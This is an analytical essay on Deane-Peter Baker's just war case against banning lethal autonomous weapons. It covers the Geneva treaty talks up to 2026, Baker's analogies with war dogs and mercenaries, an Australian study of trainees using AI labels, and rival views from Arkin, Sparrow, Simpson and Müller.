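# Deane-Peter Baker and the Just War Case Against Banning Killer Robots

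## The proposed ban and the just war rules used to judge it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, and campaigners call it a killer robot. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should prohibit such weapons, restrict them, or leave them to the existing laws of war. Many ethicists have debated the same question using just war theory, the moral principles on when states may go to war and how they may fight. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, concluded in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) that the ethical objections do not justify a ban. The Catholic Church draws on the same tradition but opposes giving any lethal decision to a machine.

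Strictly speaking, a ban is a treaty that prohibits states from developing or using autonomous weapons. A moratorium only pauses the work while people decide what to do, and restrictions allow the weapons in some places or against some targets. The difference matters because a good argument for restrictions can be a poor argument for a ban, and because the treaty now under discussion in Geneva would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

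### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The key word is "select", which means that the system's sensors and software determine which particular vehicle, radar or human being it strikes. A person still switches the weapon on and usually decides where and for how long it will operate. A weapon with a supervisor who can call off the attack still counts if it needs no further input to proceed.

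A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition. Its crew may be thousands of miles away and the aircraft may hold its own course, but a person watches the video, picks the target and fires. The definition also excludes software that only recommends targets, such as a program that might sift surveillance footage and produce a list for an officer to approve or reject item by item. This distinction is less clear in practice than on paper, because an officer who approves each entry after a few seconds adds very little judgement, and people tend to trust a machine's output over their own doubts, which psychologists call automation bias.

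The definition covers some weapons that are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can in automatic mode detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire faster than any crew could. Hardly anyone objects to this. The directive exempts such defensive systems from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate.

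Diplomats have settled on a definition close to the American wording. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), describes a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The version the experts adopted in September 2026 excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents. So a drone that circles over a district until its software matches something below to a target profile is autonomous, but a cruise missile that an officer sends against a specific bridge at a specific time is not, even if it steers itself there.

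It is hard to determine how many weapons of that second sort armies have used. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The rules of just war

Just war theory has two parts, *jus ad bellum*, which concerns the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello*, which concerns conduct during the fighting. A side can satisfy one set of rules and violate the other, as when an army defending its country against invasion commits massacres. The tradition runs from Augustine and Thomas Aquinas to secular philosophers such as Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern statement. Much of *jus in bello* is also treaty law, known as international humanitarian law,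 which is why lawyers and ethicists debating autonomous weapons so often seem to be having the same argument.

*Last resort* is a rule about the decision to go to war. It allows a government to start a war only when peaceful means have failed or offer no reasonable hope. If two states dispute an island and mediators are close to a settlement, a government that storms the island's garrison breaks the rule, even if its troops fight impeccably. The rule is relevant to autonomous weapons because a government that can send machines in place of its own soldiers may find wars easier to start.

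*Discrimination*, which lawyers call distinction, is the rule of conduct that soldiers may aim attacks at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. A patrol that takes fire from a farmhouse may shoot back at the gunmen, but not at the farmer running across the yard with a spade. The rule also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so the patrol may not shoot a gunman who has thrown down his rifle and raised his hands. Sensors may get better at telling a spade from a rifle, which is a problem of perception, but recognising a surrender takes some grasp of what a person means by a gesture.

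*Proportionality*, in the conduct of war, requires that the expected harm to civilians from an attack on a legitimate target not be excessive in relation to the military advantage sought. If a single mortar team is firing from the roof of an apartment block where thirty families are sheltering, discrimination permits an attack on the team because it is a lawful target, but destroying the whole block to stop one mortar would be excessive. It might not be excessive if the men on the roof were directing an offensive about to overrun a city. There is no agreed scale for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and experienced commanders disagree about such cases, so it is hard to say what a programmer should write or what a machine would have to learn.

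*Responsibility* is more a condition for the other rules to have any force than a separate rule on the classical lists, because somebody must be answerable when those rules are broken. If an artillery officer misreads a map and shells a school, investigators can find out who read the map, who passed on the coordinates and who gave the order, and a court can punish or clear each of them. If an autonomous weapon shells the school instead, the commander who launched it did not choose that target, the programmer had never heard of the town, and the machine cannot stand trial. Critics say this creates a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing. Whether the gap is real is one of the main points in dispute.

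### Two kinds of argument for a ban

A critic of autonomous weapons can use these rules to argue in either of two ways, and treating the two arguments as one causes much confusion.

One kind of argument for a ban is contingent, meaning that it depends on how the weapons will behave. People who make it predict that autonomous weapons will break the rules by mistaking civilians for fighters, misjudging proportionality, causing wrongful deaths for which no one is responsible, or tempting governments into wars they would otherwise avoid. Evidence can count for or against each prediction. Since human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and sometimes on purpose, a fair test has to compare the machine with the people it would replace, not with perfection. A weapon that is too dangerous to use in a crowded market may also be safe against warships in mid-ocean, so a contingent argument tends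 to justify restrictions more readily than a ban. Justifying a ban requires a further claim, for instance that armies would not respect the restrictions once they had the weapons.

The other kind of argument is that a machine's decision to kill is intrinsically wrong, whatever the results. Its usual form is the dignity objection, the claim that being killed on a machine's decision wrongs the victim, however accurate the machine is, because no one has considered the victim as a person first. Better engineering cannot answer this objection, so it has a wider reach than any argument based on predicted error rates. But its proponents have to explain how autonomous weapons differ from older ways of killing that also involve no thought about the individual, such as firing a shell at map coordinates.

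If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than the best-trained soldiers in every setting, and had a clear chain of command behind it, someone with a contingent objection should drop the objection and might even conclude that armies ought to use the weapon. Someone with an intrinsic objection would have no reason to change their mind. The responsibility gap falls between the two kinds of objection. Legislators can fix it if the problem is only that present law doesn't assign blame to anyone, but it is closer to an intrinsic objection if no human could ever deserve blame for what such a machine does.

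Treaty proposals draw on both kinds of reasoning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The objection to unpredictable weapons is entirely contingent, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot apply discrimination or proportionality to it. The prohibition on targeting people rests partly on the danger to civilians and partly on the intrinsic objection that software should not choose which human beings die.

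### The talks in Geneva

States are discussing the proposed ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate agreements, called protocols. Campaigners often cite the precedent of 1995, when its members prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and because the convention works by consensus, a single government can block a decision.

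Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the member states set up the formal group of governmental experts that has met since. Progress was slow. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That same year the convention's members gave the experts the more modest task of formulating the "elements" of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

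After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to shut the weapons down where feasible. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The experts could not agree on what to prohibit. At a preparatory meeting later that month, the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

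Governments then came to the November review conference far apart on what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol and have a draft ready within a year. A proposal for a protocol by 2028 had broader backing. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number of countries supporting binding rules at around 100. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a campaign tally from halfway through the conference, gave nearly the same figure. Guterres, the ICRC and Pope Leo XIV also supported binding rules.

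The United States, Russia and Israel led the resistance. 日本時事新聞 reported that in a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. The United States added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia's delegate had made a similar case in September, arguing that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that there are no convincing arguments for preventive prohibitions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. These arguments against a ban are also contingent.

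The positions of some large military powers are less clear. China told the September meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In the same session, Britain called the convention the right forum but took no position on whether rules should be legally binding. Japan had said in 2024 that it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding provisions. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted on a call to start negotiating an instrument. In that vote, 163 states were in favour and five were against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China was among the nine that abstained.

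A majority was not enough in Geneva. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the drafts changed. By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later that night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three that phrase had gone, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and is openly disappointed, but the news agencies also describe Russian opposition and a weakened text.

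The conference closed after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November 2026 (some reports give the 20th, its scheduled last day). It instructed the experts to draw up an instrument by consensus and to report in 2028. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and the experts must also consider whether that law needs further development. They are to recommend, again by consensus, whether the result should be a binding protocol. The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

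Supporters could still negotiate a treaty outside the convention, and The News International reported that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do so. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines, which they banned in a 1997 treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably begin without those three countries too, and would leave the states best able to build the weapons free to keep building them.

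## Deane-Peter Baker's case against a ban

Baker wrote about mercenaries before he turned to autonomous weapons. In 2011, while teaching philosophy at the US Naval Academy, he published *Just Warriors, Inc.*, a study of the ethical objections to private military contractors. From 2017 to 2019 he sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (IPRAW), a network of researchers that gives non-partisan advice to national delegations in the UN debate. He combined the two subjects in *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where it appears in a part headed "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons".

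In that chapter he called some of the most common objections "overstated, misguided, or otherwise dependent on outside circumstance". A year later, in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Baker (2022) sorted the objections into three pairs: trust and reliability, control and accountability, and motives and dignity. He granted that each was a significant challenge but concluded that even together they did not justify a ban, a position compatible with wanting tight restrictions.

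Baker is fairly guarded about the weapons' benefits. In UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots* (2022), a university article about the book, he lists proponents' arguments that robots can take over "dull, dangerous and dirty" jobs, that they don't shoot wildly out of fear or anger, and that a ban would give an advantage to whoever ignored it. He himself predicts that autonomous weapons will play little more than a supplementary role for some time, because sophisticated ones will be expensive and rare and simple ones won't be able to do much. That prediction already looks doubtful in light of the war in Ukraine. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) write in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army, that autonomous drones have played a key role in Ukraine's war strategy.

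### Mercenaries and war dogs instead of film robots

In the opening chapter of *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Baker argues that many real autonomous weapons will run on "relatively pedestrian algorithms", unlike the killer robots most people picture, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks these comparisons mislead because the film machines are intelligent enough to turn on their makers. He wrote in 2022 that AI was nowhere near that level of intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but his distinction between an intelligent weapon and a merely autonomous one doesn't depend on that estimate. The distinction does limit his case, less of which will apply as the software in weapons becomes more general. Baker accepts that there are good reasons to be very cautious about weapons with human-level intelligence, and says that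 people would then have to decide whether the machine itself could bear responsibility.

Baker thinks animals are a better guide. In the seventh century BC the horsemen of Magnesia, a Greek city in what is now Turkey, sent dogs into the Ephesian ranks ahead of their spears and cavalry. During the Second World War the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a glide bomb by pecking at the image of a ship. Another American project planned to drop bats carrying small firebombs over Japanese cities. Some of the bats got loose on a US base and burned a hangar and a general's car. The government later cancelled the project because the atomic bomb took priority.

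Baker thinks the closest parallel to an autonomous weapon is the combat assault dog that accompanies special forces. It carries a camera, enters buildings ahead of the soldiers and attacks anyone it finds armed. Once released, the dog chooses whom to attack, which is roughly what the American directive means by autonomy. The soldiers usually do the killing, but Baker cites an unconfirmed newspaper report that a British patrol's dog killed a gunman in northern Syria in 2018. The patrol had been ambushed, and the dog went alone into the house where the shots were coming from. He knows of no published ethical objection to using dogs this way, apart from concern for the dogs.

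Others had compared autonomous weapons to dogs before Baker did. *Autonomous Weapons*, a military article published in The Strategy Bridge in 2017, says that weapons combining several kinds of sensor come closer to a dog's ability to tell targets apart than the crude heat- and radar-seeking missiles already in service. Baker adds a comparison with mercenaries. Critics accuse mercenaries of lacking something that a proper soldier has, and they make a similar complaint about robots.

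### Trust, accountability and dignity

Later philosophers reconstruct Machiavelli's case against mercenaries as three objections: they aren't bloodthirsty enough, the temptations of political power make them untrustworthy, and they fight from the wrong motives. Baker dismisses the first because lacking a killer instinct may make a soldier useless but doesn't make him wicked. He replies to the second that national armies are at least as tempted to seize power.

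Robots have no political ambitions, so trusting them is a matter of reliability, meaning whether the weapon does what its users expect. Soldiers trust dogs in this sense without supposing that a dog understands the mission. They learn how a particular animal behaves under fire and use it accordingly. That kind of trust extends only as far as their experience, and while a handler may have worked with the same dog for years, an officer may receive a drone whose software changed last week. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article in a military ethics journal, argues that a laboratory score tells us little until we know who is using the system and where, and that the fair comparison is between people fighting with autonomous weapons and people fighting with ordinary ones.

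Baker's comparison with dogs helps his case most on accountability. *When Robots Go To War* notes that military working dogs are plainly conscious but have no individual responsibilities for which anyone could punish them. If a dog mauls a man who is surrendering, investigators ask about the handler, the training and the officer who sent the dog in, and nobody concludes that no one is responsible. The mercenary comparison also supports holding the people in charge responsible. In an essay on a UN resolution against mercenaries, Baker (2011) argued that contractors who work for a state are its agents, just as its soldiers are, so the UN should focus more on whoever employs them. A critic can answer that a handler knows the dog and can usually see what it is doing, and that it would be unfair to blame an officer for a distant machine's actions if the officer could neither foresee nor stop them.

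The 2011 essay is also the best guide to Baker's thinking about motives. Mercenaries fight for money, but soldiers are paid too, and every profession has people who value money above everything else. The Flying Tigers, American airmen who fought Japan under contract to the Chinese government, were mercenaries. So was Bob Denard, who tried four times to overthrow the government of the Comoros. Baker can't find a feature that condemns both. If he is right, the lack of a noble motive doesn't by itself make a fighter's conduct wrong, and a robot, which has no motives, is incapable of cruelty as well as mercy. Human soldiers can have good motives, but they don't always act on them. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and their co-authors recall the Royal Marine sergeant who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention.

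The dignity objection is harder to answer by analogy. The dog in Syria did not understand that its victim was a person. If the dog did the gunman no special wrong, a machine's lack of that understanding can't be enough to wrong anyone either. But the absence of published objections is weak evidence that people have none. Armies seldom use dogs to kill, and many people would probably find such a death degrading if they thought about it. The handler had also chosen where to send the dog, a house from which men were shooting.

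### Whether two partial likenesses add up

Each comparison matches a feature that critics dislike in robots with something armies already use that shares it. If people accept the second thing, the feature can't be decisive on its own. This is a fair way to test one objection at a time, but people may accept the mercenary and the dog because each comes with a safeguard that the robot lacks. A mercenary may fight far from his employer, but he knows a court can punish him. A dog's handler is usually close enough to call it off, and the dog can do only limited harm in one building. Nobody can punish an autonomous drone, or call it off if it is two hundred kilometres away with its radio jammed.

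An army may be able to do without either safeguard while the other is in place, but it doesn't follow that it can do without both, and Baker's conclusion is about the objections taken together. The bats would have been a closer match than the dogs, since nobody could have recalled or punished them once they were loose over a city, but they would also have burned down houses regardless of who lived there. Baker needs an example that lacks both safeguards and that armies use without scandal. The homing torpedo, which appears in his earlier work on targeting, is one.

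### How much a soldier has to know about the target

Baker dislikes the phrase "meaningful human control", because meaningless control would hardly be control. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting* (2018) he proposed "morally appropriate degree of control" instead. The degree required rises with the potential for unjustified harm and varies with the setting. For example, police officers in many countries carry much the same rifles as soldiers, but usually without automatic fire. Automatic fire gives the shooter less control over where each bullet lands, which can be acceptable in battle but almost never on a city street.

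Baker argues that critics of autonomous weapons apply to all of war a standard that suits an infantryman at a checkpoint. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that recognising a legitimate target often depends on subtle cues such as tone of voice and body language. But a sniper can't hear the target's voice, and the pilot of a fast jet who bombs an insurgent command post perceives neither cue. Requiring such cues would rule out almost every long-range weapon. This is a good reply to Human Rights Watch, but a critic could make the more modest demand that a person examine the evidence about a particular building before it is bombed, as intelligence officers had done in Baker's example.

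The ICRC's objection was closer to this modest demand. It argued in 2018 that the user of an autonomous weapon approves only a description, such as a type of armoured vehicle, without knowing which vehicle the weapon will attack, where, or when, so the user arguably applies no intent to each specific attack. Baker agrees that this describes the Harop, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area until it detects an air defence radar's emissions and then dive on the source. "But so what?" he asks. A helicopter crew that launches a Mk 46 torpedo at a fleeting sonar contact means it to sink any enemy submarine within range, even if it isn't the one the crew detected. Navies have used the Mk 46 since the early 1960s, and nobody has suggested that its users lack intent.

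He adds the case of gunners who fire back at an enemy battery. They intend to kill everyone operating it but don't know who is there. They now saturate a patch of ground with high explosive, and an autonomous weapon might let them narrow the attack. Baker concludes that the real worry is how much one must know before killing in war, and that autonomous weapons should not face a higher standard than the weapons armies already use.

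The examples show that a general intent is enough for some lawful attacks, but Baker has chosen favourable ones. Radars and submarines are military objects, and few civilians live near a submarine. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the disarmament group Article 36, urged negotiators to consider weapons that target people separately. Baker's artillery case does involve people, but the gunners know where and roughly when their shells will land. The crew firing the torpedo has just detected a submarine, and the torpedo runs for minutes. A munition that circles for hours may find its radar after a school bus has parked beside it, when the commander's assessment of the risk to civilians at launch is out of date. The attack can then be disproportionate even if the commander's intent was clear.

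Like torpedoes, anti-personnel mines cannot be recalled or punished, and most states have banned them. They differ from torpedoes mainly in where they lie, how long they stay active and whom they can hit. Rules on use could in principle control all three, which favours restrictions over a ban. But states tried restrictions on mines first, and many turned to a ban because they found the restrictions too weak.

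### Rules of use without a verdict on the weapons

Baker has also helped to draft rules of this kind. He was on the four-person steering group for a meeting of ethicists, lawyers, technologists and military practitioners in Canberra in April 2019, and by August the participants had a first list of principles. In *Introducing Guiding Principles for the Development and Use*, Baker, Hahn and colleagues (2020) explained that states would need an alternative to a ban if the Geneva talks headed for stalemate. They noted that no major power had shown any sign of supporting an outright ban, and that governments had failed to outlaw bombing from aircraft in the 1920s and again in the 1930s.

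Baker and his co-authors took as their model the Montreux Document on private military companies. UN efforts against mercenaries had not produced a ban, so the Swiss government and the ICRC brought states and experts together and left out the question of whether anyone should hire such companies. The group restated the relevant law and described good practice for states that hire them. The document is not binding, but Baker and his co-authors judge that it has been very influential.

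The Canberra Working Group's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* likewise take no position on whether armies should have the weapons. There are six principles:

1. International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.
2. Humans are responsible for their use.
3. That responsibility covers effects that people could reasonably have foreseen.
4. Autonomy should give commanders more control over outcomes.
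5. The weapons must fit into the normal system of command.
6. Appropriate use depends on the context.

Much of this is uncontroversial by now. The GGE on LAWS had similar language in its draft of December 2025.

The sixth principle has the most practical content. The greater the risk to civilians, the higher the rank that must authorise an attack and the more recent the authorisation must be. Commanders must also limit how long a weapon operates by itself, which would help with the munition that circles for hours. An appendix lists the checks before flights by a crewed bomber, a remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one. The lists are almost identical, except that an authorising officer signs the first two aircraft over to a captain. The autonomous aircraft has no captain, so its authorising officer answers for all the checks, including the criteria for attack programmed into it. This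 leaves a definite person to question afterwards, although the principles make people responsible only for intended and foreseeable effects.

The lawyer Thomson Chengeta doubts that the Montreux model transfers to autonomous weapons. States could set aside the question of whether mercenaries are legitimate because mercenaries can obey the laws of war. But whether some autonomous weapons are lawful is part of the dispute, and it makes little sense to write good practice for an unlawful weapon. Chengeta also objects to the group's statement that it is "erroneous" to speak of delegating responsibility to a machine. People can wrongly leave a judgement to something incapable of making it, and Chengeta wants the law to prohibit weapons designed that way. The two claims are compatible, since an officer who leaves a dog alone to guard a checkpoint remains to blame for what happens there even though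 nobody at the checkpoint is exercising judgement.

Chengeta raises a more serious difficulty for Baker when he remarks that campaigners want to prohibit weapons designed to select and attack targets without human control, not all autonomy. Baker's standard already rules out any use of a weapon without the appropriate degree of human control. He and Chengeta differ mainly over whether a weapon's design can make it fail that standard in every setting, and so whether it should be banned before anyone uses it.

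### The human in the loop

Many people would address the problem of control by keeping a "human in the loop", so that the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. In *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* (2026), Baker told The Australian, a national newspaper, that this is not the final answer because it requires a reliable communications link, and anyone who has one "might just as well use a remotely piloted system". That argument seems too hasty, because a remote pilot has to fly one aircraft continuously, whereas one person could approve shots from a dozen drones over an intermittent link, though some targets would be lost. Baker also called it misguided to talk about "ethical" weapons, since the commander or operator decides what is ethical and the question is whether the tool can act accordingly. He added that designers mostly prevent such weapons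 from learning during operations because they recognise that it would be far too risky.

His other doubt is empirical. He said nobody really understands whether having a human in the loop affects outcomes, or whether automation bias leads operators to go along with the machine. The American advocacy group ARI is more confident that oversight fails. It argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that when machines act faster than people can think, supervisors who are only there to intervene end up rubber-stamping the machines' decisions. The Australian Army study that Baker co-wrote is relevant, but it tested a person taking advice from AI, not one supervising an autonomous weapon.

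In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon covering a patrol from 500 metres away. Each watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds in which a stranger appeared and produced either a firearm or a harmless object, which was a camera in one series and a phone in the other. The trainees could click to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips carried labels like those produced by "vision AI", software that detects and names objects on a screen, and the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. The first 54 trainees saw sharp footage. When the labels made no difference to their decisions, the researchers blurred the footage for the other 27, expecting that they might rely on the labels more.

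Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the labels in either round. The object in the stranger's hand mattered far more. For a figure in military clothing, in sharp footage with a wrong label, they used their model to estimate a 94% chance of a correct decision when the figure held a rifle. The chance fell to 32% when the figure held the unusually shaped camera, meaning trainees would usually have shot the person holding it.

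The paper nevertheless describes the trainees as hesitant to fire. It reports that with sharp footage they were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures are inconsistent with the model. They fit the overall success rate of 78% only if they instead mean that 96% of decisions to hold fire and 69% of decisions to shoot were right. In that case, nearly a third of the shots were mistakes.

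In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the labels had so little effect because people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool, and because the briefing, which warned that labels might be wrong, made the trainees sceptical. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first error. So people may rely on such systems too little as well as too much.

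However, the study was too small to rule out a real effect. For a figure in military clothing with a rifle, in blurred footage, the model predicts 87% correct decisions with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but with 27 participants even that gap was not significant. The trainees also had plenty of time, and several complained that the clips dragged, whereas ARI is worried about operators who have almost no time.

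The trainees also did the shooting themselves. Someone overseeing an autonomous weapon has to approve or stop an attack the machine has already prepared, and may find it easiest to go along with it. The paper still treats the trainees' reliance on their own judgement as a reason to keep autonomous weapons within "human-in-the-loop" frameworks. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Baker's remarks to the newspaper. It is also an odd conclusion to draw from the trainees' performance, because they trusted their own eyes and often shot someone holding a camera.

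## Other just war ethicists who accept some weapon autonomy

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts from mistakes like those of the Australian trainees. He thinks machines could eventually obey the rules of war better than soldiers do. Baker's comparisons with dogs and mercenaries suggest only that autonomous weapons are no worse in principle than what armies already use. Arkin and the philosophers Thomas Simpson, Vincent Müller and Don Howard go further and argue that some of these weapons could make civilians safer, though they disagree about what the weapons would have to achieve.

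An invented example shows the differences. An army has to clear enemy fighters from a building where civilians are sheltering. If it sends soldiers, commanders expect to lose two of them and kill one civilian. If it sends a robot, they expect to lose no soldiers and kill two civilians. Sending the robot reduces expected deaths, excluding enemy fighters, from three to two, but doubles expected civilian deaths. Someone who cared only about the total would send the robot.

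### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives six reasons to expect machines to behave better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. Its sensors may be better than human eyes and ears, and it can combine reports from many sources faster than people can. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their abuses, and knowing this might make them behave better.

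Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property without need, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

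That survey is old and covers only one country's forces in one counterinsurgency war. It supports the claim that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but it measured mistreatment short of killing, and many civilians die without anyone being angry at them. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), an attack on autonomous weapons, cite an estimate that misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. An autonomous weapon that identified targets poorly would make the same mistakes, even without anger.

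Arkin also needs to know how often machines misidentify people, and there is much less evidence about this. His laboratory had only a prototype, tested in simulation, when he wrote *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). The Australian trainees made errors often enough to help his case, but that study tested only people's judgement.

Arkin expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and then only in narrow situations in wars between states. He called a ban premature but supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. If they ever protected civilians better than soldiers do, he thought there might be a moral duty to use them.

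Arkin's test is whether a robot harms fewer non-combatants than soldiers would, so he should reject the robot that kills two civilians, even though it saves a life overall. If engineers improved it until commanders expected it to kill an average of one civilian for every two such buildings, he should accept it.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University and a supporter of a ban, thinks this is the wrong standard. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse it by saying that other soldiers kill three. We can reasonably demand that people never attack civilians deliberately or carelessly, even though they often do. Sparrow argues that an army that sends a machine knowing it will sometimes break the rules can defend the decision only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

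Sparrow also doubts that machines can understand the context of a fight. In some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and an unconscious soldier can look like one lying in ambush. In 2016 he could not imagine how a computer would make such judgements without human-level intelligence. He made an exception for limited settings such as submarine warfare, where he thought machines might prove more reliable than people. Researchers would have to test his doubt again on today's systems.

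### Simpson and Müller on sharing risk

Soldiers who take every precaution still kill some civilians by accident, and few people conclude that no army may ever fight. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask when accidental killings by a machine could be acceptable in the same way. They want an answer that doesn't depend on counting lives saved and lost, because under just war theory, each person has rights that saving more lives cannot override.

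Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. A second almost removes the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times greater for the other million, and 11 die. This saves more lives, but the million at greater risk can fairly complain that the government has endangered them for other people's benefit. Simpson and Müller then add a third policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, so that 10 die. The benefits are unequal but everyone is safer, and if no policy could spread them evenly, nobody has much of a complaint.

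The robot that kills two civilians is like the policy that sacrifices the million, because it protects soldiers by endangering civilians. The robot that kills 0.5 civilians makes both groups safer. Simpson and Müller require an autonomous weapon to put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and to keep that risk as low as technology allows. The robot that kills 0.5 meets the first condition, but it would fail the second if engineers could feasibly have reduced the figure to 0.3. Some military ethicists think an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller reject this view, but admit that it would permit some weapons that their conditions rule out.

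Arkin would agree with them about both robots. They might disagree if the 0.5 were an average and a few people, such as deaf residents who didn't hear the robot's order to lie down, were in greater danger. Fewer civilians would die than if soldiers went in, which meets Arkin's test, but the deaf residents would be in the same position as the sacrificed million.

The weak point in this argument is its comparison with human soldiers. Simpson and Müller liken the civilians to villagers below a new dam, who face a new risk that it will burst but are safer from ordinary floods. Floods come whether or not anyone builds a dam, whereas an army chooses to attack. Sparrow makes a similar point about civilians who say they would prefer robots to badly trained, heavily armed teenagers. Their preference is rational, but the attacker is responsible for both dangers, so their consent is close to coerced.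 The comparison seems fair if the army has a just cause and would fight anyway. But an aggressor has no right to attack the building, so it can't rely on the comparison.

Simpson and Müller don't claim that meeting their conditions is enough to justify a weapon. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", and they want governments to license autonomous weapons only after thorough testing. They expected the easiest cases to be in the air, under water and on nearly uninhabited land.

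### The responsibility gap

Simpson and Müller wrote mainly to answer an argument Sparrow published in 2007. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime for doing this. Sparrow argued that the designers are not responsible for the aircraft's decision, because they built it to learn and to act in ways they could not predict. He also argued that the commander is no more to blame than if a subordinate had disobeyed orders, and that the machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. He concluded that an army may not use a weapon that is likely to kill people in ways nobody can be held responsible for.

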